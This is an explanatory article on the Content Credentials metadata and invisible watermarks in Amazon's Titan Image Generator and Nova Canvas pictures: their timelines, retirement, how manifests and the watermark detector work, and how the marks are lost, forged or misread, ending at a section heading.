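# Content Credentials and Invisible Watermarks in Amazon's Titan Image Generator and Nova Canvas

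## The two image generators, their two marks and the dates

Titan Image Generator and Nova Canvas were Amazon AI models that generated pictures from written descriptions. Amazon sold access to both through Amazon Bedrock, a service from its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), for using AI models over the internet. Titan Image Generator appeared as a preview in November 2023, and Nova Canvas followed in December 2024. Amazon put an invisible watermark into the pictures from both, and from September 2024 it also added Content Credentials, a signed record of the picture's origin inside the image file. Both models reached their scheduled end-of-life dates in 2026, but the marks still matter because pictures that customers made with the models are still in circulation.

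### Two models for businesses

Amazon aimed the models at companies. ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients* (2023) contrasted Amazon with Adobe and Google because Amazon was selling its generator only to enterprise customers. When Titan left its preview, AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator model in Amazon Bedrock now generally available* (2024) named advertising, e-commerce, media and entertainment as the industries likely to use it. The typical user would be a developer at, say, an online shop who wanted many product pictures. The shop's visitors would see the pictures without using Bedrock themselves, and could not trace them to Amazon's model unless the pictures carried some kind of mark.

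Customers could use the Bedrock console, a web page, or have their own software send requests through the API. The simplest request was a description in English. Customers could also send an existing image for Titan to edit, and set the dimensions of the result and the number of variations. According to AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 models*, each request contained a block of general settings common to all tasks and a block specific to its own task. AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator v2 is now available in Amazon Bedrock* announced that version 2 added background removal and image conditioning, in which the customer supplies a reference picture for the model to follow. Customers could also specify a picture's colours by their codes, or train the model further on pictures of a particular product or pet so that it generated the same subject each time.

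The code sample in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock で Amazon Titan Image G1 を呼び出してイメージを生成する* has a function that takes a prompt and returns an image in base-64, which represents binary data as ordinary text characters. The customer's software then turned the text into an image file. Amazon ran the model on its own servers, so the image already had its marks when it arrived and the customer did not need to add them.

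Nova Canvas did much the same job as Titan Image Generator. AWS released it in a family of five models, alongside Nova Micro, Lite and Pro, which produced text, and Nova Reel, which produced video. *Nova Canvas*, the model's page in the Bedrock documentation, describes a generator that took text and image prompts and had built-in controls for watermarking and content moderation.

Bedrock also offered other companies' models. When Amazon (2023) introduced Titan Image Generator, the catalogue already included Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. A picture made with Bedrock might therefore have come from another company's model, and Amazon's detector checks only for Amazon's own watermark.

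### Metadata and watermark

Metadata is information that a file holds alongside its main content. A phone photograph, for example, usually holds the date and the type of camera. Content Credentials are metadata in a format that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes as an open standard. The C2PA data in a file form a block called a manifest, which contains statements about the file, a digital signature that lets a reader check who issued them, and a hash. The hash is a short value that software computes from the file's content. It changes if the content changes, so it ties the statements to that particular file. For Titan, the statements covered the model, the platform and the type of task, according to AWS's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024). Because the standard is open, anyone with compatible software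 can read a manifest without asking Amazon. But the manifest is stored alongside the pixels in the file, so it is easy to copy the image without it, for example by taking a screenshot.

An invisible watermark is a pattern in an image's pixels that is too faint for people to see but can be found by a matching detector. Copying the pixels also copies the pattern, so a watermark can survive a screenshot that loses the metadata, although editing may damage it. The watermark is useless without the matching detector, which in this case belonged to Amazon. It also provides less information than a manifest, which can contain a short history of the file. Amazon's tool reported whether it had found the watermark, along with a confidence level.

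A company might want both marks because different events destroy them. If an advertising agency makes a picture with Titan and posts it on a website whose software discards metadata, the Content Credentials are lost and only the watermark remains. If the agency instead retouches the picture so heavily that the detector misses the watermark, but uses an editing program that preserves Content Credentials and adds to them, the metadata remains. The marks also suit different people. A newspaper's picture desk with a C2PA reader can check files from many companies' generators in the same way, whereas the watermark is mainly useful to someone who already suspects Amazon's model and has access to Amazon's tool.

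### Chronology

Amazon did not introduce the two marks together.

- 29 November 2023: Amazon previews Titan Image Generator, with an invisible watermark in its images, at AWS's annual re:Invent conference; the date is that of SiliconANGLE's *AWS rolls out new Titan AI models for image and text generation* (2023).
- 23 April 2024: AWS releases Titan Image Generator for general use, along with watermark detection, the tool that checks an image for the watermark.
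- 6 August 2024: AWS releases version 2 of Titan Image Generator.
- 12 September 2024: Amazon joins the steering committee of the C2PA.
- 20 September 2024: AWS posts the notice that images from Titan versions 1 and 2 now carry Content Credentials.
- 3 December 2024: AWS releases Nova Canvas, with both marks from the start.
- 17 June 2025: Content Credentials begin in video files from Nova Reel 1.1.
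- 30 June 2026: scheduled end of life for Titan version 2.
- 30 September 2026: end of life for Nova Canvas.

For almost ten months, Titan images had a watermark but no Content Credentials. This period includes the first six weeks of version 2, so the version number is not enough to determine which marks an image should have. Nothing can be inferred from a missing manifest in a Titan picture from the summer of 2024. Content Credentials may have reached customers somewhat earlier than 20 September, the date of AWS's notice.

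The first watermark was proprietary. VentureBeat's *Amazon unveils Titan image generating AI* observed in 2023 that Amazon appeared to be using its own technique, while other companies had adopted the C2PA's system. ETCentric repeated the contrast and reported an AWS executive's remark linking the watermark to the AI safety promises Amazon had made at the White House that July. The criticism was fair about checking, because nobody outside Amazon could look for the pattern without Amazon's tool, which was not generally released until nearly five months after the preview. It was less apt as a comparison of techniques, since a generator can supply both a pattern in the pixels and a signed manifest. Amazon eventually supplied both, keeping the watermark when it adopted Content Credentials. C2PA (2024), which announced the company as a new steering committee member, presented that adoption as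 a gain for transparency, and AWS's notice about Titan followed eight days later.

Sources also differed on the watermark's purpose. ETCentric wrote that it was meant to protect intellectual property. In the notice released with the detector, AWS (2024) instead cited transparency about AI-generated content and reducing misinformation, and suggested users such as news organisations, risk analysts and fraud teams. AWS's account fits the tool better, because the detector could show that a picture came from Amazon's Titan model but not who owned it.

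### Withdrawal from Bedrock

AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* describes two steps in retiring a Bedrock model. The model first becomes "Legacy" for at least six months. New customers cannot use it then, existing customers may lose access after 15 days without activity, and nobody can start a new job to customise it. The model then reaches its end of life, and requests to it fail. AWS does not move customers to another model automatically, so software that depends on the retired model stops working unless the customer has rewritten it to call a different one.

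Nova Canvas became Legacy on 30 March 2026 and had exactly the six-month minimum before its withdrawal. AWS now lists it as removed, with an end date of 30 September, in the Regions (AWS's term for its groups of data centres) in Northern Virginia, Ireland and Tokyo. A Nova Canvas picture could still have been made after that date, because AWS allows a customer and a model's provider to arrange continued access privately, and it warns that a model may remain active in Regions outside its list.

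The evidence for Titan version 2 is less direct. An earlier edition of AWS's schedule, *Model lifecycle*, lists the model as becoming Legacy on 30 December 2025 and ending on 30 June 2026. The later edition doesn't list it, either among the models still due to end or among those that have ended. It also omits Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two Anthropic models that were due to end in May and June 2026, and its oldest end date is 7 July. Most likely AWS removed the older entries and Titan version 2 ended on schedule.

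Neither edition of the schedule gives an end date for Titan version 1. AWS promises to keep a model on Bedrock for at least twelve months after launch, which would have kept version 1 available until at least April 2025 if AWS counted from the general release. The earlier edition, which AWS seems to have compiled around the spring of 2026, omits both active models and models past their end date. Version 1 is missing from it, and also from the undated list of available models in AWS's *Overview of Amazon Titan models*, which includes version 2. So version 1 was probably gone by that spring, before version 2.

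Nova Canvas was already being withdrawn when Business Insider reported in late July 2026 that Amazon was scaling back most of its Nova models. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* listed Canvas and Reel among them, along with the more powerful Premier and Omni, and said the company was concentrating its remaining effort on one new frontier model. It added that some staff spoke of "KTLO" mode, short for "keep the lights on". The reports do not establish that this decision caused the withdrawals. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) treated AWS's published deadlines separately from the reported cutback, and the dates support that distinction, because Titan version 2 had been Legacy since December and Nova Canvas since March. The cutback may well have been under way inside Amazon by then, but the press reports do not date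 it that far back.

It is unclear whether Amazon has a successor to Nova Canvas. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, took the products announced at re:Invent 2026, which opened on 30 November, as a sign that Amazon still wants to be more than a supplier of infrastructure for other companies' AI. Ergo, the model that made the headlines, has trained parameters that anyone can download. The title of クラウド Watch's *AWSの「re:Invent 2026」が開幕* (2026) names Ergo and a new chip, the Trainium3SR. In *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*, Haranas (2026) picked out the eight most important launches, and the introduction also leads with an open-weight model and a chip. Neither that title nor that introduction mentions an image generator. This is weak evidence, since a modest image model could easily have missed the headlines, and it leaves open whether any replacement would carry the same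 marks.

### The documents behind the account

Most of what outsiders know about the two marks comes from Amazon's own documents. AWS's notices, each a few paragraphs long, are the best source for dates, but they read like advertising. The longer posts on the AWS News Blog add demonstrations. The Bedrock user guide contains the working instructions, but AWS revises it in place, and Titan version 2 disappeared from the lifecycle schedule between one edition and the next. In an AI Service Card, AWS states a model's intended uses, design choices and limitations. The Titan card (AWS, 2024) covers version 2 as of 3 December 2024, and in it AWS advises customers to test the model on their own content. Amazon also describes how it built and evaluated the Nova family, which includes Nova Canvas, in a technical report.

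In its notices, AWS wrote that Titan images had the watermark and the metadata "by default", which would ordinarily suggest a setting the customer could change. In the user guide, however, it states without qualification that the model adds both to all generated images. Documents like these are good evidence of what Amazon built and when it released it, but much weaker evidence of how well the marks survived after customers passed the images on, because Amazon was also selling the generators.

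## Content Credentials: what the metadata said and how it was checked

If a picture from Titan Image Generator or Nova Canvas still had its manifest, outsiders could check where it came from and roughly what the model had done.

### How a manifest works

A generator's software builds a manifest in four steps.

1. It writes assertions, which AWS defines as statements of fact about a file. They can cover the creator, the date, the licensing terms or the AI model.
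2. It computes a hash of the file and adds this as another assertion. Every manifest must have this "hard binding", which ties it to one exact version of the file.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim, along with their hashes.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds, and attaches a certificate. In the certificate, an outside body called a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to the signer.

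C2PA guidance also requires an actions assertion, which records whether the software created a new file or opened an existing one for editing. For a generative model's output, the action is "created", and another field gives the source as a trained algorithm.

A program that reads the manifest recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the recorded one, then checks that the signature matches the claim. Finally, it traces the certificate through the authorities that issued it to one on a list that the program trusts. C2PA (2025) calls this route the chain of trust and notes that digital communications have relied on the same model for decades.

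Changing even a single bit of a signed image produces a different hash, as AWS explains in an article about its work for the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, so the program finds a mismatch. The mismatch doesn't show the size of the change, and editing one pixel produces the same warning as replacing a whole face. The editor could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the claim would no longer match Amazon's signature. Signing again with another key would put a different signer's certificate in the file. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists this kind of re-signing among the weaknesses of metadata and notes that a forger can also paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture. Deleting the manifest is even easier and leaves an ordinary image file. An editor who uses C2PA software can instead change the picture openly, because the program signs a new manifest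 that lists the edits and links to the earlier version.

The hash does not cover the whole file, because the manifest usually sits inside the file and the hash has to skip at least the bytes it occupies. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) calls this "weak file integrity", since a reader cannot detect changes within the excluded range. It argues that a reader should be able to detect a change to any bit, including in other metadata. For a Titan picture, this probably matters more for a caption or date stored with the image than for the pixels.

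### What Amazon recorded

According to AWS, Amazon added three fields at no additional charge: the model, the platform and the task type. The AI Service Card for Nova Canvas (AWS, 2025) lists the same three fields as the card for Titan. They do not include the customer's name or the prompt, so a viewer could learn that a picture came from Amazon's model but not who had requested it.

The task type matches a setting in the customer's request. In an AWS code sample for generating a picture of a parrot eating a banana, the setting is "TEXT_IMAGE", which means the customer supplies a description and the model generates a new picture. Colour-guided generation can also work from just a description and a list of colour codes, but most of the other tasks start from an existing picture. In inpainting, the model redraws an area that the customer has marked. Outpainting keeps the main subject and replaces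 the background, or extends the picture beyond its borders.

Consider an illustrative example, which does not come from a real file. A furniture shop photographs an armchair in its warehouse and wants to show it in a sunny living room. It sends Nova Canvas the photograph, a mask marking the chair as the area to preserve, and a description of the room. The important entries in the manifest would be:

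- Model: Amazon Nova Canvas
- Platform: Amazon Bedrock
- Task type: outpainting

If the shop's website labelled the picture only "made by AI", a customer might wonder whether the chair existed. The task type shows that the shop supplied an image and the model generated the surroundings. But the shop could have sent a drawing or a picture from another generator, and "outpainting" would also describe a photograph whose edges the model had extended. AWS's short list of fields does not show whether the manifest also included a record of the original picture.

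The task type could matter more with a news photograph. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine picture of a protest could have asked Titan to redraw a small patch of sky. The result would have had Amazon's signed record of AI generation, and a label with only the words "made by AI" would have made the whole scene look invented. From the task type "inpainting", a careful viewer can at least infer that there was an earlier image and look for it.

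### Why Amazon joined the C2PA

Amazon took a seat on the C2PA's steering committee as part of its adoption of Content Credentials, joining Adobe, the BBC, Google, Intel, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic. In the C2PA announcement of September 2024, Vasi Philomin, AWS's vice president of generative AI, said that the growing use of generative AI made transparency about digital content imperative. Philomin described the credentials as a further step after the invisible watermark.

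Amazon also had customers who wanted to show that their footage was real. The announcement included a plan to add Content Credentials to AWS Elemental MediaConvert, a service that converts video for broadcasters and other media companies, so that news organisations and their partners could check where footage came from. Amazon carried out the plan. AWS's *C2PA manifest structure* describes manifests in which MediaConvert records that it opened and converted a video. Amazon therefore had a commercial interest in wide adoption of the standard, as well as the public reasons Philomin gave.

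### Checking a picture with Verify

AWS told people to check a Titan picture by dragging the file into Verify, a public website that reads Content Credentials, which they could use without an AWS account. According to *Trust lists*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which provides open-source tools for the standard, Verify displays the certificate owner's name and the time of signing if it recognises the signer's certificate. If it doesn't, it displays a message saying so. Developers can run the same kind of check on their own computers with c2patool, a free program.

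AWS's *验证 C2PA 清单*, a guide to checking MediaConvert's manifests, says a successful check confirms that the manifest was signed with the specified certificate, that nobody has modified the content since, and that the statements are intact. The same reasoning applies to images, so a valid manifest from Titan is strong evidence that Amazon signed the file and that the picture has not changed since.

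A valid Content Credential is not evidence that the picture is true. Someone could publish a Titan image of a flood with its credentials intact and caption it as a flood that happened yesterday. In its 2024 announcement, the C2PA blurred this point by promising that consumers could verify the "origin and authenticity" of Amazon's AI-generated content. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* objects that the standard was not designed to determine authenticity and that its advocates have sometimes overstated what it delivers. The objection is fair here, because "origin" was accurate but "authenticity" was right only in the narrow sense that the file had not changed.

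A missing manifest is even easier to misread. The World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of C2PA metadata can itself lower trust in a file. The opposite mistake is to assume that an unmarked picture must be a photograph. It may have come from a generator that never used the standard or from Titan before September 2024, or it may have lost its manifest. AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model* acknowledges this last possibility, saying that Verify should identify a Titan image "unless the metadata has been removed".

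### How pictures lose their credentials

People often remove the metadata by accident when they take a screenshot, or sometimes just by how they save the file. When The Decoder tested a video from OpenAI's Sora, the site's download button preserved the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

Uploads are harder to handle because a social media platform usually converts a file to its preferred size and format, which changes the data. If the platform copied the old manifest into the new file, the hash would no longer match. Simmons and Winograd (2024), in *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media*, point out that warning users about every innocent change of this kind would teach them to ignore the warnings. To preserve the history, a platform would have to sign a new manifest that recorded the conversion. Most upload paths strip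 the credentials instead, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

A 2025 test by The Washington Post supports that description. The newspaper uploaded an AI-generated video to eight large platforms, and all eight removed its digital marker, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see this.

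Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a broader test on 21 September 2026. They made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms, though YouTube received only the eight videos. Before uploading, the researchers could detect provenance signals in 15 of the files. After 24 hours they counted the AI labels, then downloaded the files they could and checked those files again.

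| Platform | Uploads that the platform labelled as AI | C2PA data in the downloaded files |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | None found |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | TikTok's own, added with its label |
| X | 7 of 17 | None found |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | Found in some files |

Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still detect. A later viewer could learn from TikTok's new C2PA data that TikTok had labelled the file as AI, but that doesn't replace the generator's record of the model and task.

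The test did not include Titan or Nova Canvas, and it used at most one image and one video per tool. For still images, the download check covered only TikTok and X, because Instagram only allowed users to download videos. Adobe's image is probably the closest comparison for an Amazon picture, since it had C2PA metadata but no watermark that the researchers' tools could find. Instagram labelled it, but TikTok and X did not.

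A platform may also fail to read credentials that arrive intact. The IPTC, a standards body for the news media, described a March 2026 audit by the publication Indicator in which Pinterest detected OpenAI's C2PA metadata but missed Google's. The two companies were using different versions of the standard. A platform whose reader was built for a different version could also have missed a Titan manifest from 2024.

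### Old files and the trust list

Customers who kept their original downloads should still have the manifests. Software checks a manifest using the file and a list of trusted certificates, without contacting the model, so Amazon's withdrawal of the models does not invalidate the manifests, although the list has changed.

Early users of Content Credentials relied on an interim trust list. Until the end of 2025, developers could buy a certificate from any authority and ask for it to be added to the list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*. The C2PA opened a stricter conformance programme in June 2025. Applicants must document how they protect their signing keys, among other things, and certificates now come from authorities on an official trust list. The first Titan and Nova Canvas manifests are older than the programme, so their certificate could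 have been on the interim list but not the official one. AWS's advice to use Verify is indirect evidence that it was on the interim list.

It is unclear whether Amazon moved either model to a certificate that the official list supports. The list names certificate authorities, not the companies that sign files, so Amazon's certificate is supported if it leads back to a listed authority. The C2PA's public Conformance Explorer has the current lists of authorities and approved products. Amazon had little time to make the change. In February 2026, the certificate company SSL announced that it was the first publicly trusted authority to issue the new kind of certificate (*SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates*, 2026). By then Titan version 2 was already a Legacy model, and Nova Canvas became one the following month.

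If Amazon stayed with the interim list, its old files can still count as valid. The C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026 but promised that content signed while a certificate was valid would always count as valid under the older trust model. A reader still needs to know when a file was signed. Software can get proof from a time-stamping authority, which receives a hash and returns it with a signed date. *Content Credentials*, the C2PA's technical specification, explains that this time-stamp lets readers go on checking a signature indefinitely. AWS's descriptions of its image metadata don't mention time-stamps. Without one, a reader may be unable to confirm, once Amazon's certificate has expired, that the file was signed before then.

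The Content Authenticity Initiative says Verify still uses the interim list, but expects the site to switch to the official one at some point. Verify could then list the signer of an untouched Titan picture as unknown instead of showing a name. The picture's hash and signature would still match, so an unrecognised signer on an old file would not be a sign of tampering.

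## The invisible watermark and the limits of its detector

A Titan or Nova Canvas picture that has lost its manifest may still have the invisible watermark. To find it, a detector has to distinguish a faint signal from the picture's own detail. The detector can miss a watermark or report one in a picture that has none.

### How a pixel watermark works

*Media Integrity and Authentication* describes a watermarking system as an encoder and a decoder. The encoder slightly alters the content to insert the mark, and the decoder later extracts the mark, even from an altered copy.

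A simple textbook scheme shows how an invisible watermark can work, although Amazon's own method may be quite different. A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values from 0 to 255. The encoder uses a secret key to assign each pixel a value of +1 or −1 at random, then adds it to the pixel's brightness. People can't see such a small change. The detector, which has the same key, subtracts the picture's average brightness from every pixel, multiplies each result by that pixel's +1 or −1, and averages the products.

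In an unmarked picture the positive and negative products nearly cancel, so the score is close to 0. In a marked picture the score is close to 1, because every pixel contributes an extra 1 (+1 times +1 and −1 times −1 are both 1). If the brightness values have a standard deviation of 50, chance typically moves the score of a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture by about 50/1,024, or 0.05. A score of 1 is about 20 times larger than that, so the detector can reliably detect a pattern that people can't see.

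Editing a picture can disrupt the detector's calculation. Flipping the picture moves the altered pixels out of line with the key, so the score drops to about 0 unless the detector also tries a mirrored key. Rotating or resizing the picture breaks the alignment too. Colour inversion replaces each brightness value with 255 minus that value, which turns the score from 1 to −1, so the detector has to recognise negative scores as well. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may include some of the pattern. A stronger pattern would survive more of these changes, but people would notice it if it were too strong.

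Many newer systems use neural networks for both parts and hide a string of bits instead of a single pattern. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested Pixel Seal, Meta's 256-bit watermark, in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. Their detector decoded the bits from each image and counted how many matched the expected string. An unmarked image should match about half of them by chance, and an undamaged watermark should match nearly all, so they set the threshold halfway between, at 75%. A damaged watermark would still count as detected if it matched 80% of the bits, but not if it matched only 70%.

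Raising the threshold makes the detector miss more damaged watermarks, while lowering it produces more false alarms. If the bits from unmarked images were as random as coin tosses, the chance of at least 192 out of 256 matching would be far below one in a trillion. The bits from real images may not be that random, so a developer has to measure the false-alarm rate on a large number of unmarked images.

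A good watermark can survive ordinary handling. Nemecek and colleagues compressed their watermarked images, cropped them slightly, and simulated the quality loss from taking and sharing a screenshot. Their combined check of watermark and manifest classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including the altered ones. The result is encouraging for pixel watermarks in general, but they did not test Amazon's.

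### What Amazon disclosed about its method

Some systems add the watermark to a finished image, while others insert it as a diffusion model turns random noise into a picture. On 4 December 2024, the day after the Nova launch, Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI* described watermarks incorporated "directly into the image and video generation processes". That suggests the watermark is inserted during generation, but it could also mean that Amazon's servers added it to the finished picture before returning it. The service card, AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), doesn't settle the question, because watermarking isn't among the five steps it lists between the customer's prompt and the finished image.

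According to Amazon Science, the image watermark was robust to rotation, resizing, colour inversion, flipping "and other efforts to remove the watermark". This is useful because each of the four named changes would defeat the simplest version of the textbook scheme. But the list leaves out cropping and JPEG compression, which are common when people share pictures online. Amazon mentioned compression only for video, where the watermark was designed to withstand H.264, a common video format. It also gave no limits, such as how small a picture could become before the detector failed.

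Amazon did not describe the watermarking algorithm in its launch posts, the Bedrock user guide or the two service cards, and *WMCopier* (2025), a paper on watermark security, classes the system as closed-source. Secrecy makes some attacks harder, but it also means that outsiders can evaluate the watermark only by submitting images to Amazon's detector.

AWS said the detector could recognise pictures from both the original Titan model and versions that customers had trained further. According to the AI security company HiddenLayer, Titan also watermarked pictures that it had only edited, so a positive result could come from a real photograph in which Titan had replaced one object.

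### The iguana and the meerkat

Antje Barth, who promotes AWS's tools to developers, demonstrated the detector in an April 2024 AWS post, *Amazon Titan Image Generator and watermark detection API are now available*. Barth wrote a short program that sent an image file and the identifier for Titan version 1 to the new API, DetectGeneratedContent, which returned a result and a confidence level.

The first picture was a green iguana from Barth's earlier post about the Titan preview. The API returned "GENERATED" with a confidence level of "HIGH". Barth then tried a picture of a meerkat facing the sunset, made with Stable Diffusion XL, the Stability AI model that Bedrock also offered. The API returned "NOT_GENERATED".

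An AI model had generated the meerkat too, so "NOT_GENERATED" would be false if read as "not made by AI". It meant only that the detector had found no Amazon watermark. Barth concluded that Titan "most likely" hadn't made the picture. That conclusion depends on how often the detector misses Titan's watermark, especially in edited pictures. The Bedrock console had a clearer message for the same outcome, "Watermark NOT detected".

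The demonstration showed what the tool did, but two pictures are too few to show how reliable it was. Barth didn't describe editing either picture, so the iguana was probably an easy case.

### What Amazon said about accuracy

Amazon described the watermark's strength and the detector's accuracy differently over time.

| Date | Strength or accuracy | Effect of editing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The watermark can't be "cropped or compressed out" | None, for those two changes |
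| April 2024 | The watermark is "tamper-resistant" | Confidence may be low |
| December 2024 | The watermark is robust to rotation, resizing, colour inversion and flipping | Confidence scores help to identify edited images |
| August 2026 | Detection is "highly accurate" | Results may be less accurate |

Gizmodo reported the earliest and strongest claim about the watermark, drawing on an interview that Vasi Philomin, the AWS vice president, had given to The Verge. "Tamper-resistant" is a more modest description, since a resistant watermark can still fail. It is also easier to defend, because Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that a broad class of invisible watermarks can be removed. By late August 2026, AWS was warning in the user guide that the detector's result might be less accurate for any modified image.

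The meaning of the confidence level also shifted. In an April notice, AWS (2024) presented the score as a measure of how reliable a detection was, even for a modified image. In December, Amazon Science wrote that scores would replace yes-or-no predictions and help to show when someone had edited a picture. A single number may not serve both purposes. A low score could come from a heavily edited Titan picture or from an unrelated photograph that happened to resemble the watermark slightly, and a user would want to treat those cases differently.

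It is also unclear how much the December change added, because the API had already returned "HIGH" for the iguana in April. The console instructions from August 2026 mention only two outcomes, watermark detected or not detected.

AWS gave no error rates for the detector in any of these documents or in the service cards. Both cards state only that a "detection solution" can check for the watermark, although they include detailed figures for other parts of the models. *Amazon Titan Image Generator* reports that Titan blocked 90% of harmful prompts in one test and that version 2 allowed 91.6% of harmless prompts in another. For Nova Canvas, AWS reported 98.8% and 98.1%. Evaluating a watermark detector requires a similar pair of measurements, the share of marked pictures it finds and the share of unmarked pictures it correctly leaves alone.

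### Why the missing error rates matter

Even a small false-alarm rate can make many positive results wrong if most of the images are unmarked. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company checks 1,000,000 images, 10,000 of which Titan made. If the detector finds the watermark in 95% of the Titan images, it correctly identifies 9,500 and misses 500.

If the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the detector also flags 990 of the other 990,000 images, and about 91% of its 10,490 positives are correct. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it wrongly flags 9,900 images, and only about 49% of its positives are correct. Both versions of the detector find the same share of Titan's images, so the company could not tell from the 95% figure alone which one it had bought.

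The reliability of a positive result depends on the mix of pictures as well as the detector. Suppose instead that a newspaper checks 1,000 suspicious images and Titan made half of them. With the same 95% detection rate and the worse false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector gives 475 correct positives and 5 false ones, so about 99% of its positives are correct. A result of "GENERATED" is therefore much more likely to be correct for a picture that someone already had reason to suspect than for one from a scan of a huge archive. The confidence level can't account for this difference, because the detector has no information about the collection the pictures came from.

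The real false-alarm rate of Amazon's detector may be far below 0.1%, in which case accidental matches would hardly matter. A customer could estimate the rate by running the detector on pictures known not to come from Amazon's models. If it raised no false alarms on 3,000 of them, the customer could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1% for pictures of that kind. Measuring missed watermarks would require a separate test on Titan or Nova Canvas pictures, cropped, compressed and retouched in the ways the customer expected.

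Neither test would account for deliberate deception. HiddenLayer reported a flaw in both versions of Titan Image Generator that let people forge or remove the watermark, and AWS had fixed it by 13 September 2024. Doubts about forgery remained, because *WMCopier*, a paper published in March 2025, describes tests in which Amazon's detector accepted forged marks on real photographs. A positive result is still useful evidence, but it should not be the only evidence in a dispute where someone has a motive to make a real photograph look artificial.

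A genuine watermark can cause the same confusion. *Media Integrity and Authentication* points out that after a small AI edit to a real photograph, a checker that reads only the watermark may label the whole picture synthetic. Amazon's detector had no message to indicate that a real photograph had been slightly edited.

### Who could use the detector

During the 2023 preview, only AWS could check for the watermark. An Amazon spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company would share tools with other organisations later. In April 2024, AWS made detection generally available in the Bedrock console and offered the API as a preview. Both were available in its Northern Virginia and Oregon Regions.

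Researchers could test Amazon's claims because they could send pictures to its watermark detector. Some competitors allowed less access. *WMCopier* contrasts Amazon with Google, which did not let users run its detector at the time.

When it launched the Nova models in December 2024, Amazon promised that an API would soon let anyone detect the watermark easily. Amazon Science added that the new system would cover both images and videos. More than 20 months later, the user guide described something narrower:

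- The API was still a preview, and AWS warned that it might change.
- Detection worked in the same two US Regions as in April 2024.
- The latest AWS software development kits (SDKs), the packages that developers use to call AWS services, did not include the detection API. AWS recommended removing the current kit from a separate working environment and installing a version that had it.
- The tool recognised watermarks from Titan and Nova Canvas. The console accepted JPG and PNG files of up to 18 MB, and the instructions did not mention video.

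Amazon kept part of its promise by extending detection to Nova Canvas. But the detector was not readily available to "anyone", because using it required signing in to the AWS console or installing a special version of a developer kit. Someone who saw a suspicious picture on a news site could check its Content Credentials with Verify much more easily. The guide also described console detection as a public preview, although AWS had announced its general availability in 2024. It is unclear whether AWS had changed the tool's status or just used the label loosely.

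Restricting access to a detector may improve security, because an attacker who can query it freely can use its results to improve an attack. *Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its detector to the public. This risk may have influenced Amazon, but Amazon gives no reason for the long preview in its user guide.

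It is unclear whether the detector still works. According to Barking Iguana's *Proving Where AI Content Came From*, a blog post available in late November 2026, the Bedrock user guide and API reference no longer explain how to run watermark detection. The guide still had full console instructions on 29 August, so if the post is right, AWS removed them around the time it retired Nova Canvas. The claim is unconfirmed, and the blog's author discloses using a language model for help with research and editing. AWS could also have removed the instructions but left the detector running. If it has switched the detector off, the watermarks are still in the images, but outsiders have no official way to find them.

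### Reading the two marks together

Credentials and a watermark are more informative together, but a watermark alone does not meet the standard for high confidence in *Media Integrity and Authentication*. The report considers 60 combinations of results from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, which is a value computed from the picture that stays similar after small edits. Only 20 combinations give high confidence, and all of them depend on a matching C2PA hash. A watermark can help meet that standard if it contains a reference number that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. The detector AWS described returned a result and a confidence level, without any such link.

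The marks can also contradict each other. Nemecek and colleagues use the term "authenticated fake" for a picture with an AI watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't disclose the use of AI. A reader who finds both marks therefore needs to check who signed the manifest and what it states. The table below assumes that the credentials are valid and signed by Amazon, and that the reader has access to a working detector.

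| Marks found | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|
| Credentials only | Amazon signed this exact file, and the manifest identifies the model and task. The detector probably missed the watermark. |
| Watermark only | An Amazon model probably made or edited the picture, but the reader can't tell how much of it is AI-generated. The credentials may be lost, or Titan may have made it before AWS announced them in September 2024. Forgery is possible. |
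| Both | This is the strongest evidence that the picture came from an Amazon model. The manifest shows whether the task was generation or editing. |
| Neither | The origin is unknown. The picture could be a photograph, another company's AI image, or an Amazon image that has lost both marks. |

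## What Amazon had promised, and how far the marks met it

On 21 July 2023, four months before the preview of Titan Image Generator, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments on AI at the White House. In the fifth, the companies promised "mechanisms that enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated".

The promise was not legally binding. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) presents the commitments as voluntary and as a first step towards binding rules, and lists no penalties. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report from the same day, noted that the commitments did not specify who would hold the companies accountable.

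### Whether the promise covered Titan

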